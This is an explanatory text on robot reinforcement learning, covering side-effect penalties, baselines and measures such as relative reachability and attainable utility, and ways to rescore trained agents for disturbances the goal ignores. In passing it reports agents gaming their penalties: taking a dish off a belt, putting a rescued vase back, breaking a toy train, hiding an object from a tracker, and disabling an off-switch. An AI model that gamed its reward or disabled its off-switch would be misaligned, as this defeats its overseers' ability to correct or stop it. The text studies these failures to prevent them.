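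*Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kilic, Drexel and colleagues, 2026) groups short sequences of actions by their effects. An encoder assigns each sequence one of a limited number of codes. A second network predicts the outcome from the code and the current state, and both learn to minimize the squared prediction error. Two sequences with different leg movements can share a code if they take the robot to the same place.

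This grouping depends on which features count as the outcome. Only two of the 69 numbers in the state of OGBench's humanoid give its location, so if the networks had to predict all 69, the codes would mostly describe posture. Kilic and colleagues therefore predict only the "task-relevant" features, though the goals are still full states. Their method takes the task-relevant features as given, whereas the earlier methods tried to work out which features those are.

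### Success tests written by a model

A designer can also describe the task in words and ask a language model to choose the features and write the success test as code. Or the designer can give images from the end of an episode to a model that accepts them and ask whether the task is done. Unlike a Gaussian fitted to 30 examples, such a model may reflect the fact that people don't want their glasses broken.

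A goal test written as code gives the same answer every time, so if the model leaves out the condition that the cube be at rest, the test accepts every sliding cube that meets the other conditions. But a person can read the code and notice what is missing. A model's judgement from an image is harder to inspect, and the image may not show every feature that matters. A single picture doesn't show speed, and the gripper may hide whether it is still holding the cube.

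Even a fairly accurate judge can be misleading early in training, when few episodes succeed. Suppose it accepts 95% of successful episodes and 5% of failed ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 episodes.

| Agent's true success rate | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted episodes that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
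| 80% | 760 | 10 | 1% |

At the start, almost three quarters of the rewarded episodes are failures. The table also optimistically assumes that the judge's errors are random and occur at a constant rate. If the judge reliably marks one kind of failure as a success, and that failure is easier than the task, training makes it more common, as with the arm that hid the object from its tracker. The error rate measured on ordinary episodes before training can then be far too low.

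A designer can check a model-written test against end states that a person has already accepted or rejected, such as the eight states for the cube on the shelf. A short list is good for finding missing conditions but gives little information about how rare errors are. If a test makes no mistakes on eight randomly chosen states, its true error rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 states without a mistake. Those states should come from the trained agent as well as from people, because the agent is more likely to find states that the test wrongly accepts.

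## Protecting the rest of the scene without adding it to the goal

A designer can protect a glass by adding a condition to the success test, but this becomes impractical on a kitchen counter with 30 objects. Giving each object a target position and rotation takes 180 numbers, and as with a full-state goal, the arm would have to put back any mug someone moved. If the designer leaves all 180 numbers free, the arm can break anything in its way. Most users want something in between, where objects may end up anywhere but the arm should move them only when there is good reason to.

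### A penalty for change

AI safety researchers call such disturbances "side effects". Their usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the penalty into two choices: a baseline state b to compare the scene with, and a measure d of how far the scene deviates from it. With the sparse reward, this gives

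r = −[f_g(s′) = 0] − β d(s′; b)

where the weight β sets how much a disturbance costs compared with a step outside the goal.

A penalty for each broken glass can also limit further damage after an accident. If the goal only requires that no glass breaks, the arm has already failed once it breaks one, so without the penalty it has no incentive to avoid breaking a second.

### Three baselines for one table

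Suppose an arm has to move a red cube, and a blue cube stands nearby. A person sometimes moves the blue cube too. Let d be the blue cube's distance in centimetres from its position in the baseline state, added up over an episode of ten steps. There are three common baselines:

- Starting state: the scene at the beginning of the episode.
- Inaction: the scene as it would be now if the arm had done nothing since the beginning.
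- Stepwise inaction: the scene as it would be now if the arm had done nothing on its latest step only.

| What happens | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person moves the blue cube 30 cm at step 5 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, but the arm puts it back at step 6 | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| Arm knocks the blue cube 10 cm at step 3 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Same, but the arm puts it back at step 6 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
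| Arm puts down the red cube, and at step 8 the person moves the blue one 30 cm to make room | 90 | 90 | 0 |

With the starting-state baseline, the arm is penalized for changes the person makes, so it can reduce its penalty by undoing them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They tested it in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. With this baseline and two of their three deviation measures, the agent took the dish off the belt, although this didn't help with its task. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that was penalized for every change from the starting state, including the movement of a toy train. It immediately broke the train to keep it in place.

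The inaction baseline removes this incentive but creates another, called offsetting. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This is less likely with the Fetch reward, because the agent loses a point for every step after it puts the object back. If avoiding the penalty were worth more than a point per step, the agent would have had no reason to do the task.

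The stepwise baseline avoids both problems, but as the table shows, it penalizes the arm by 10 for knocking the blue cube away and by another 10 for putting it back. The simple version also misses delayed effects. If the arm sets a cube rolling towards the edge of the table, the cube will soon fall even if the arm does nothing more, so the fall itself adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen next from both states if the arm stayed still, and compare the two futures. If the simulation includes the person's reactions, the arm would also receive a penalty in the last row of the table.

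In 2018, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues found that the stepwise baseline worked best overall. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), they recommended comparing with inaction from the beginning instead. In their example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it.

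"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. In the 2018 paper, it means the agent is switched off for that step. If a robot's fingers open when the power is off, a glass in its grip falls when the agent does nothing, so the agent can drop the glass without a penalty. A designer could define doing nothing as holding still, but that is not always safe either. The 2018 paper gives the example of a car that crashes on a winding road if the driver does nothing.

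### Measuring lost options

Distance is a poor measure of damage. Moving a glass 10 cm along a table does no harm, but moving it 10 cm over the edge breaks it. A simple alternative is to penalise the agent when it can no longer return to the baseline state. However, this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

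Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps that the best policy needs to get from state x to state y. If y is out of reach, R is 0. The deviation is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum covers all |S| possible states y. The penalty rises when a state becomes harder to reach than it is from the baseline, and the agent gets no credit for states that become easier to reach.

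Suppose γ is 1 and a room has several vases, each intact or broken. The agent can't repair a vase but can still reach every other arrangement. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking k gives 1 − 2^(−k). This is better than a constant 1, but the eleventh vase adds only 0.0005. To penalize each broken vase equally, a designer would have to change the measure, for instance by adding up a separate penalty for each object.

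In a grid world where a box blocks the way, the agent can push the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, or take a slightly longer route that leaves it movable. Either choice makes the starting state unreachable. The agent took the longer route under all three baselines when relative reachability was used, but always pushed the box into the corner with the simpler measure.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses other tasks instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns a Q-function Q_i for each. The penalty for action a is

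λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, nothing)

Suppose there are three auxiliary tasks, worth 10, 8 and 6 if the arm waits. If the arm pushes straight through a glass, the tasks are worth 10, 0 and 5. The values change by a total of 9 out of 24, so with Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 9/24, or about 0.25. If the arm goes around the glass and only the third value changes, to 5.5, the penalty is about 0.014.

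The formula also penalises increases, because otherwise an agent that expects a person to switch it off could disable the switch to preserve its options without penalty. The drawback is that the formula also penalises useful changes.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five grid worlds:

| Penalty | Leaves the box movable | Avoids a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put a rescued vase back on the belt | Lets a moving pallet pass |
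|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, inaction | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The penalised agents in this table had a perfect model of their world, but a version that learned without one disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised increases, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for attainable utility itself.

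Five random auxiliary rewards were enough because many tasks depend on the same things, such as being able to move around the room. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) showed that a single random reward function was enough to prevent many side effects in SafeLife, a set of larger grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.

### Using a goal-conditioned network to set the penalty

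A goal-conditioned agent estimates how hard it is to reach other goals. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used these estimates to reward an agent for keeping possible future goals within reach. If a goal is n steps away from the current state and would be n′ steps away if the agent had done nothing, the reward for that goal is proportional to the discount factor γ raised to the larger of n and n′.

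Suppose γ is 0.95 and the blue cube would be 4 steps from a future goal if the arm had done nothing. That goal is then worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If the arm knocks the cube away so that the goal takes 10 steps, the value falls to about 0.60, and if the cube falls where the arm can't reach it, the value is 0. Bringing the cube closer earns nothing extra, so the arm has no incentive to take a cube away from a person to keep it available.

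They compared exact calculations with estimates from a network that takes the goal as an input. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Task | No extra reward | Exact values | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| One box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 |

With the network, the agent still caused 12% of the original side effects in the simplest task and 35% in the hardest. The method therefore seems less reliable in more complicated scenes, and even the hardest task is far simpler than a kitchen.

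A Fetch agent's network accepts only positions of the red cube as goals, so breaking a glass doesn't lower the value of any of these goals unless the pieces get in the cube's way. To account for the glass, the future goals have to include features that m drops. A model trained with queries could accept goals such as "glass upright on the shelf".

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to a simulated robot that sorts blocks, by estimating how much effort each placement will add to later tasks. An ordinary planner moved a white block out of the way into the blue region, then had to move it again when the next task needed that space. The anticipatory planner put the block straight into the white region, which took slightly more effort at first.

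### Protecting what other people can do

The measures so far concern the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people around it. If a robot arm puts a glass on a high shelf, it can get the glass down again, but a child can't.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen and McIlraith, addresses this in classical planning, where a state is a list of facts that are true or false and a program searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. They define a side effect as any change to a fact that isn't specified in the goal. The simplest remedy is to choose the plan with the fewest such changes. They also propose listing other agents' possible goals and choosing the plan that leaves as many of those goals achievable as possible.

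In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses. Animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck must clean four squares to keep all three goals reachable. If it can clean only three, it can keep two of them reachable.

Their programs treat the protected facts or goals as soft goals, which a plan should satisfy if possible but may leave unmet, while the truck still has to reach the factory. This resembles a penalty, except that the planner counts specific goals and needs no baseline for every moment of the journey. But someone has to supply the list, and the planner does not protect any goal left off it.

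### Inferring preferences from the scene

People have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot enters it. Shah and colleagues use the room's state as evidence of what those people want. Their algorithm assumes that a person has been acting in the room for some time, and chooses the feature weights that make the observed state most likely. These weights define an inferred reward, which the algorithm adds to the reward the designer specified.

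Suppose Alice has walked past a vase 20 times. If she didn't care about it, she would have had a 10% chance of breaking it each time, so the chance of finding it intact would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If she would always avoid the vase when she cares, finding it intact is about eight times as likely when she cares as when she doesn't. Starting from even odds, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares to 89%. An intact vase in a corner she never visits isn't evidence that she cares about it.

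In the experiments, the robot learned not to break vases or the toy train and ignored where the train was. It failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, but this changed when the algorithm was no longer given her starting position. The designer also had to supply a model of how the world works and the features, including the number of broken vases. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), simulates backwards from the observed state to sample possible histories, because histories that lead to that state are otherwise hard to find.

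### Wanted changes and the size of the penalty

A common objection is that these penalties also discourage changes that people want, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the weight β can be set so that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the broken eggs, but the reward for a slightly shorter path doesn't outweigh the penalty for a broken vase.

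Their reply works only if the reward covers the wanted change. Shah and colleagues tested a robot that had to go to a door while a toy train was running out of power. Alice wanted the robot to put a battery in the train, but using up a battery is irreversible. When the specified reward included keeping the train running, agents penalized for changes succeeded if the penalty's weight was small. When the reward covered only reaching the door, these agents let the train stop. Another agent inferred Alice's preferences from the fact that one battery was already missing and the train was running, and it supplied the battery in both cases. Shah and colleagues warn that such a robot could start doing inferred tasks instead of the one Alice requested.

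The weight has to fall within a certain range. Suppose an arm can reach its goal in 10 steps by breaking a glass, or in 16 by going around it, with a 5% chance of breaking it anyway. An episode lasts 50 steps, and breaking the glass costs P once. The three options have these expected returns:

- straight through: −10 − P
- around the glass: −16 − 0.05P
- not moving at all: −50

Going around the glass is best when P is between about 6.3 and 680. If P is lower, the arm breaks the glass, and if P is higher, the arm does nothing. The range is wide here, but it shrinks when careful movements are slow or unreliable.

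In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight β using a hidden score that measured whether the agent had behaved safely, but a designer who has such a score could put it in the reward. Their 2020 method is more realistic because it uses the largest weight with which the agent still completes its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight of an attainable-utility-style penalty while the agent is running, to control the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone or something presumably still has to recognise those outcomes.

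### Keeping the penalty when the goal changes

A penalty, such as one for breaking the glass with the swinging arm, can still be applied after relabeling if the program can compute it from recorded data. In the multi-goal interface, that data goes into the info argument, and the Farama Foundation gives state derived from the simulation as an example.

The data required in `info` depends on the baseline. For the starting-state baseline, the program only has to store the objects' initial positions. For the inaction baseline, it has to run a second simulation in which the arm never moves and store the objects' positions at each step. For the stepwise baseline, it has to simulate one step of doing nothing for every recorded transition. None of these baselines depends on the goal, so the program can compute each deviation once and use it for the original transition and all its copies. If the penalty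 is based on learned values, the stored number goes out of date as those values change during training.

A penalty can also depend on which object is supposed to move. Moving the blue cube is a disturbance if the goal is to move the red cube, but it is the task if the goal is to move the blue one. If relabeling can switch between these goals, the program has to store each object's deviation separately and leave the new goal's object out of the penalty.

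### What a collision costs in MagBotSim

MagBotSim is a simulator in which flat robots called movers hover above a tiled surface. In its pushing task, a mover pushes an object to a target position. According to Grothues and Bergmann (2024), in *Source code for magbotsim.rl_envs.object_manipulation.pushing.state_based_global_pushing_env*, the default reward for each step is:

- −10 if the mover hits a wall or another mover
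- +1 if there is no collision and the object is within 5 cm of its target
- −0.01 otherwise

A collision also ends the episode, so it lowers the total reward by much more than 10 points. Suppose an episode can last 100 steps and, without a collision, the object would reach its target at step 41 and stay there.

| What happens | Return if a collision ends the episode | Return if the episode continued |
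|---|---|---|
| No collision | 59.60 | 59.60 |
| Collision at step 20, no effect on the object's arrival | −10.19 | 49.61 |
| Collision at step 20, object arrives 15 steps earlier | −10.19 | 64.76 |
| Collision at step 100 | 48.60 | 48.60 |

An agent loses about 70 points if the episode ends at step 20, and only 10 of those come from the penalty. If the episode continued, the agent could gain by hitting a wall whenever this saved ten or more steps, but ending the episode removes that incentive.

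The same numbers would encourage crashing in a Fetch task, where grasping a block in 20 steps and holding it at the target earns −20. If a collision carried a penalty of 10 and ended the episode, the agent could get −10 by crashing on its first step. MagBotSim avoids this because the penalty for waiting is only 0.01 per step.

The environment puts both kinds of collision in info, so relabeling keeps the −10. A step with a collision earns −10 rather than +1, even if the object is at the new goal. But info also contains the number of consecutive steps that the object has spent at the original goal. An option, off by default, ends episodes early after enough of these steps. If a designer turns it on, the program will use the old count for the new goal and mark the wrong transitions as final.

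The penalty covers only collisions with walls and other movers. A mover that pushed its object into a glass would not be penalized, so a designer with a more crowded scene would have to add that kind of collision to the penalty.

### Penalties and hard constraints

An agent that is penalized for damage can still cause it if the gain outweighs the penalty. A hard constraint sets a limit, such as no broken glasses or at most one per thousand episodes, and the agent maximizes its return within that limit. This suits damage that no task could justify. It can be too strict for general protection, because a rule against all irreversible changes would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette.

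An agent also has to respect the limit while learning, when it knows little about what causes accidents. *Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses two policies. A safety policy first learns to return to a stable state, such as a balanced pole. It then stays fixed while a goal-conditioned policy learns to reach goals. Before each action, the program estimates how well the safety policy could still recover, using the average of the worst 10% of its predictions. If the estimate is too low, the safety policy takes over.

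Ordinary goal-conditioned learning with hindsight relabeling made far more mistakes than learning with the safety policy. On a cart that balances a pole, no run with the safety policy had more than 27 mistakes, but the agent reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for ordinary learning. On a simulated drone, no run with the safety policy had more than 7 mistakes and some had none, and the average success rate was almost as high as with ordinary learning.

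The method doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. In one failed episode the researchers examined, the safety policy's value estimates disagreed strongly before the mistake, which suggests that it had too little training in those states. They trained it in simulation, where a fall does no damage. To protect a glass in the same way, a designer would need a simulator that predicts when the glass tips over, and the arm would probably have to knock over many simulated glasses during training.

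## Testing a trained agent on the features its goal ignores

A penalty may keep the arm away from the glass, but the success rate can't confirm this, because the program computes that rate from the goal features alone. Someone who has to judge what "92% success" means can take five steps:

1. Record full states during the evaluation, not only achieved goals.
2. Score the same episodes again with stricter tests.
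3. Report the share of successes that pass each test.
4. Change something the goal ignores and see whether the behaviour changes.
5. Watch a random sample of successes as well as the failures.

### What to record

The 25 numbers that a Fetch agent observes cover only the block and the gripper, so the program also has to save the position, rotation and velocity of everything else in the simulator. With 200 numbers per state and 8 bytes per number, 100 episodes of 50 steps take up only 8 MB.

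The recording should cover every step, because some events leave no trace in the final state. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two existing collections of simulated tasks, LIBERO (an arm at a table) and RoboCasa-365 (a robot in a kitchen). Contact forces above 200 newtons in LIBERO typically lasted a single control step, a twentieth of a second. An object the robot had pushed out of place typically stayed there for more than 40 steps.

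Rerunning an agent is a poor substitute for recording the original run. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) used published files to rerun the winning policy from a 2025 contest with 50 simulated household tasks. On three tasks, the policy's scores differed from the posted scores by more than 27%. The researchers suspect the cause was small random differences in how the simulator draws light and shadow.

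### Scoring the same episodes again

The evaluator first needs to know what the official success rate already requires. *RLMM-Flow* (2026) counts a success only if the robot's hand ends within 4 cm and 20° of its target and the whole path is collision-free. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a success if the condition holds even momentarily. An 80% success rate under *SOLE-R1*'s rule therefore leaves much more to check.

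In an invented example, an arm has to move a block to a target on a table that also holds a glass and a second block. In 92 of 100 episodes, the block ends within 5 cm of the target. A program then applies five stricter tests to those 92 successes.

| Stricter test | Successes that pass | Share of the 92 | Left after this test and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block at rest: moved less than 1 cm in the last second | 88 | 96% | 88 |
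| Gripper released: at least 10 cm from the block | 71 | 77% | 69 |
| Orientation kept: within 20° of the start | 64 | 70% | 50 |
| Other objects unmoved: each within 1 cm of its start | 80 | 87% | 43 |
| Table unmoved: within 0.5 cm of its start | 92 | 100% | 43 |

Only 43 successes, or 47%, pass all five tests. The middle columns are more useful than the last one for comparing the tests, because the last depends on their order. For example, the arm moved another object in 12 of the successes, but five of those had already failed an earlier test. Readers can also use the recording to leave out a test. If the block's orientation doesn't matter, 60 successes pass the other four.

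The same tests are worth running on the eight failures, because a robot that misses its target can still break a glass. In Fan and colleagues' data, 58% of failed episodes violated a safety condition, compared with 22% of successful ones.

### Choosing fair tests and thresholds

Each test has to suit the task. The release test works in the example only because every target is on the table. Fan and colleagues leave out their limit on tilting a held object when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack.

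Even so, in one of their kitchen tasks, which was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy violated some condition. The task may require hard contact, or the condition may be too strict. The evaluator can settle this by finding at least one solution that passes. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether robots damage what they grip, made this check for every task.

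The thresholds also affect the result. By default, Fan and colleagues allow a bystander object to move 5 mm and a contact force to reach 200 newtons. They rescored the same episodes with other limits:

| Limit changed | Unsafe share of successes, LIBERO | Unsafe share of successes, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Displacement up to 10 mm | 17.4% | 45.8% |
| Displacement up to 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
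| Force up to 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force up to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |

An unsafe share reported without its thresholds is therefore not very informative. Comparisons between policies depend less on the thresholds. When the thresholds changed moderately, the same policy still ranked first in 39 of the 57 comparisons in which any score changed.

### What 100 clean episodes prove

In the invented example, suppose the table didn't move in the eight failures either. That makes 100 episodes without a moved table, but the true rate may not be zero. If the agent moves the table in a share r of episodes, the chance of seeing no case in 100 independent episodes is (1 − r)^100. The largest rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is

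r = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So at 95% confidence, the agent may still move the table in up to about 3% of episodes. A robot that does 50 such tasks a day could move it about three times every two days. With more clean episodes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes.

The other counts are uncertain too. With 43 full passes in 100 episodes, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from about 34% to 53%. The agent moved another object in 12 of its 92 successes. If a second agent did so in only five of 92, the evaluator couldn't yet call it more careful, because two equally careful agents would differ by that much by chance more than one time in 20.

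These calculations assume that the episodes are independent and resemble the conditions in which the agent will be used. A hundred episodes with the glass in one corner provide almost no evidence about how the agent will behave when the glass is in the middle of the table.

### Measured rates of disturbance

In *ManipulaTHOR*, Ehsani, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to drive through a kitchen, pick up an object such as an apple or a pot, and carry it to a given point. The training used 20 kitchens and six kinds of object. They reported both the overall success rate and a stricter rate that counts only successes in which the robot neither hit nor moved anything else.

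In new kitchens with familiar kinds of object, the robot succeeded in 68.7% of episodes, but it succeeded without causing disturbance in only 39.4%. With unfamiliar objects, it succeeded in 62.1% of episodes in new kitchens and 74.6% in the training kitchens, but the rates of success without disturbance were almost the same, at 32.7% and 32.2%. Knowing the room therefore seems to raise the success rate only when episodes with disturbance are counted as successes.

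In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) improved an earlier agent's network and trained it for longer. They measure disturbance by comparing where objects are at the start and end of an episode, so the robot may move something aside and put it back. Success rose from 62% to 82.7%, but success without disturbance rose only from 30% to 35.5%. About 15 of the roughly 21 points gained were therefore successes with disturbance. In one example, the robot delivers a pot to the dining table but pushes a toaster and a coffee maker off the counter on the way. Fine-tuning with a disturbance penalty raised success without disturbance to 46.5%, with overall success at 80.1%.

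More recent evaluations mostly cover vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of these models learn from demonstrations rather than a sparse reward, so their disturbance rates may not apply to a Fetch agent. But their usual success tests also set no conditions on most of the scene.

Fan and colleagues tested 18 such policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes violated a safety condition. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of successes violated one. Two of the LIBERO policies had been trained with reinforcement learning, and each succeeded unsafely in 20.0% of episodes, close to the average of 17.9%.

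Park and colleagues rescored episodes for damage to the object being moved. Simulators usually treat an egg as a rigid body that can't break, so after each episode a second program uses the recorded grip, the object's shape and published data on its material to calculate the force at which it would break or deform. The program marks the object as damaged if the recorded force was higher. Ten models successfully moved six delicate objects in 48.3% of episodes, but did so without predicted damage in only 13.5%. The published rates imply that the egg reached its target in 54 of 120 attempts, and that only one of those 54 was free of predicted damage. None of the successful grips was predicted to damage a walnut, which suggests that the test doesn't mark every object as damaged.

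| Source | Agent and setting | Success | Success that also passes the stricter test | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | new kitchens, familiar objects | 68.7% | 39.4% | 57% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | new kitchens, new objects | 62.1% | 32.7% | 53% |
| Ni and colleagues | improved agent, no penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% | 43% |
| Fan and colleagues | most successful LIBERO policy | 97.9% | 80.4% | 82% |
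| Fan and colleagues | most successful RoboCasa-365 policy | 81.9% | 44.2% | 54% |
| Park and colleagues | ten models, six delicate objects | 48.3% | 13.5% | 28% |

The last column doesn't rank the agents by care, because each study forbids different things.

### Whether better agents are also more careful

The success rate can't replace the stricter tests, because the evidence is mixed on whether more successful agents disturb less. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tested four models and found that the better ones tended to have fewer unsafe successes, with the unsafe share of successes ranging from 12.5% to 37.5%. But among five of Fan and colleagues' kitchen policies, success rose from 43.1% to 81.9% while the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%. An evaluator therefore has to measure both. *RoboEval* (2025) also supports keeping the success rate. Its measures of how a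 robot moves showed differences that success rates did not, but no other measure separated the policies as well as success did.

Averaging an agent's score on its goal with its score on the features the goal ignores can reward doing nothing. Rasouli and colleagues rescored the contest's top two policies on 20 household tasks. The ordinary score is the share of subgoals completed, and the new score withholds credit for objects that the robot dropped, mishandled or left tipped over. The average fell only from 0.256 to 0.239 for one policy and from 0.192 to 0.173 for the other, partly because the robots often failed before they could do much harm.

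A second version of the score adds a point for each supporting object, such as a chopping board, that stays within 10 cm of its place. Under this version, the winning policy scored 0.389 in the cabbage-cooking task without completing any subgoals. A robot that never moved would have scored higher. Counting only successes that pass every test avoids rewarding inaction, because an idle robot has no successes.

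### Changing what the goal ignores

Rescoring covers only the scenes the evaluator chose. If the glass always stands in a corner, even an agent with no tendency to avoid it can leave it untouched. The next step is therefore to test the agent with an object in its way.

Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, ran this kind of test on 80 simulated household tasks. They placed 6 to 15 extra objects in the space the robot moves through in a standard solution. They counted a collision when the robot moved another object by more than 1 cm, turned it by more than 0.1 rad, or pressed on furniture with more than 10 newtons for a sustained time.

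| Policy | Success, clear scene | Success, cluttered | Collisions, clear scene | Collisions, cluttered | Success without collision, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 12% | 32% | 48% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 15% | 45% | 33% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 9% | 39% | 28% |

Adding objects to the table lowered success by 9 to 13 points and raised collisions by 20 to 30. Most of the change came with the first six objects, so an evaluator may not need a crowded table. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 6 to 8 points, while new textures and unfamiliar objects hardly changed it.

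For a single glass, the evaluator can run each starting state three times: without the glass, with the glass on the direct path, and with it well to one side. The third run is a control, because an unfamiliar object may confuse a policy that uses a camera even when the object is not in the way. If the success rate stays the same and the glass on the path moves, the agent is going straight through. If the success rate falls only when the glass is on the path, the agent may be stopping in front of it or losing the block in the collision. The evaluator can tell which from the recording.

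The evaluator should also check whether the agent can perceive the glass. A standard Fetch policy has no input for the glass, so placing one in the scene can't change the arm's route before the arm touches it. The test then measures only how often that route crosses the glass. To learn to avoid the glass, the agent would need a new input and more training.

An evaluator can also change the gripper's starting pose, for example by placing it lower or on the far side of the block. According to the Farama Foundation, the gripper in FetchPickAndPlace normally starts every episode at the same point, 13.5 cm above the height of the resting block, and the block always starts with the same rotation. If the agent still succeeds from a new pose but the arm now hits the second block, its earlier avoidance of that block depended on the starting pose.

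### Watching successes

People who review recordings tend to look for the causes of failure, as when Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts go through 500 videos. A success can look just as odd. One problem Li and colleagues show from their cluttered scenes is a robot putting an apple on top of another object instead of on the table, which a loose position test might accept as a success.

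The sample of successes should be random, because a demonstration video usually shows the best ones. If 10% of successes share some fault, a random sample of 20 recordings has an 88% chance of including at least one with the fault, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance. The evaluator can then add the extremes, such as the fastest success and the one with the highest contact force.

Anything a viewer notices in the recordings can become another test. In the invented example, suppose someone watches 20 of the 43 remaining successes and sees the arm dragging the block across the table, which would scratch a real one. The recordings include the block's height at every step, so a program can count how many of the 43 episodes had a block that never left the table, without running new episodes.

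Rescored episodes can also serve as training data. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful episodes from identical starting states, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

### What the tests miss

A program can't rescore a feature that nobody recorded, and video helps only with features the camera can see. The simulator may not model a scratch, a spilled drop or a loud noise at all. Fan and colleagues use the tilt of a held object as a stand-in for spilling, and their scenes contain no people the robot could hurt.

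The recorded values may also be wrong. The simulator MuJoCo computes contacts once per time step, which smooths out brief impacts, so Fan and colleagues warn that its peak forces are partly artefacts. Park and colleagues have not yet checked their damage predictions on real objects, and their method doesn't cover drops or knocks. In Ehsani and colleagues' simulated kitchens, the robot picks up anything that touches a sphere at the end of its arm, so it can't crush an object by gripping too hard.

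Trials on a real robot avoid these problems, but they are slow, and small samples give imprecise estimates. In a pilot with a small real arm, Fan and colleagues judged safety from video and found that four of the 26 successes were unsafe. This shows that unsafe successes also occur outside simulators, but the 95% interval for their true share runs from 6% to 34%.
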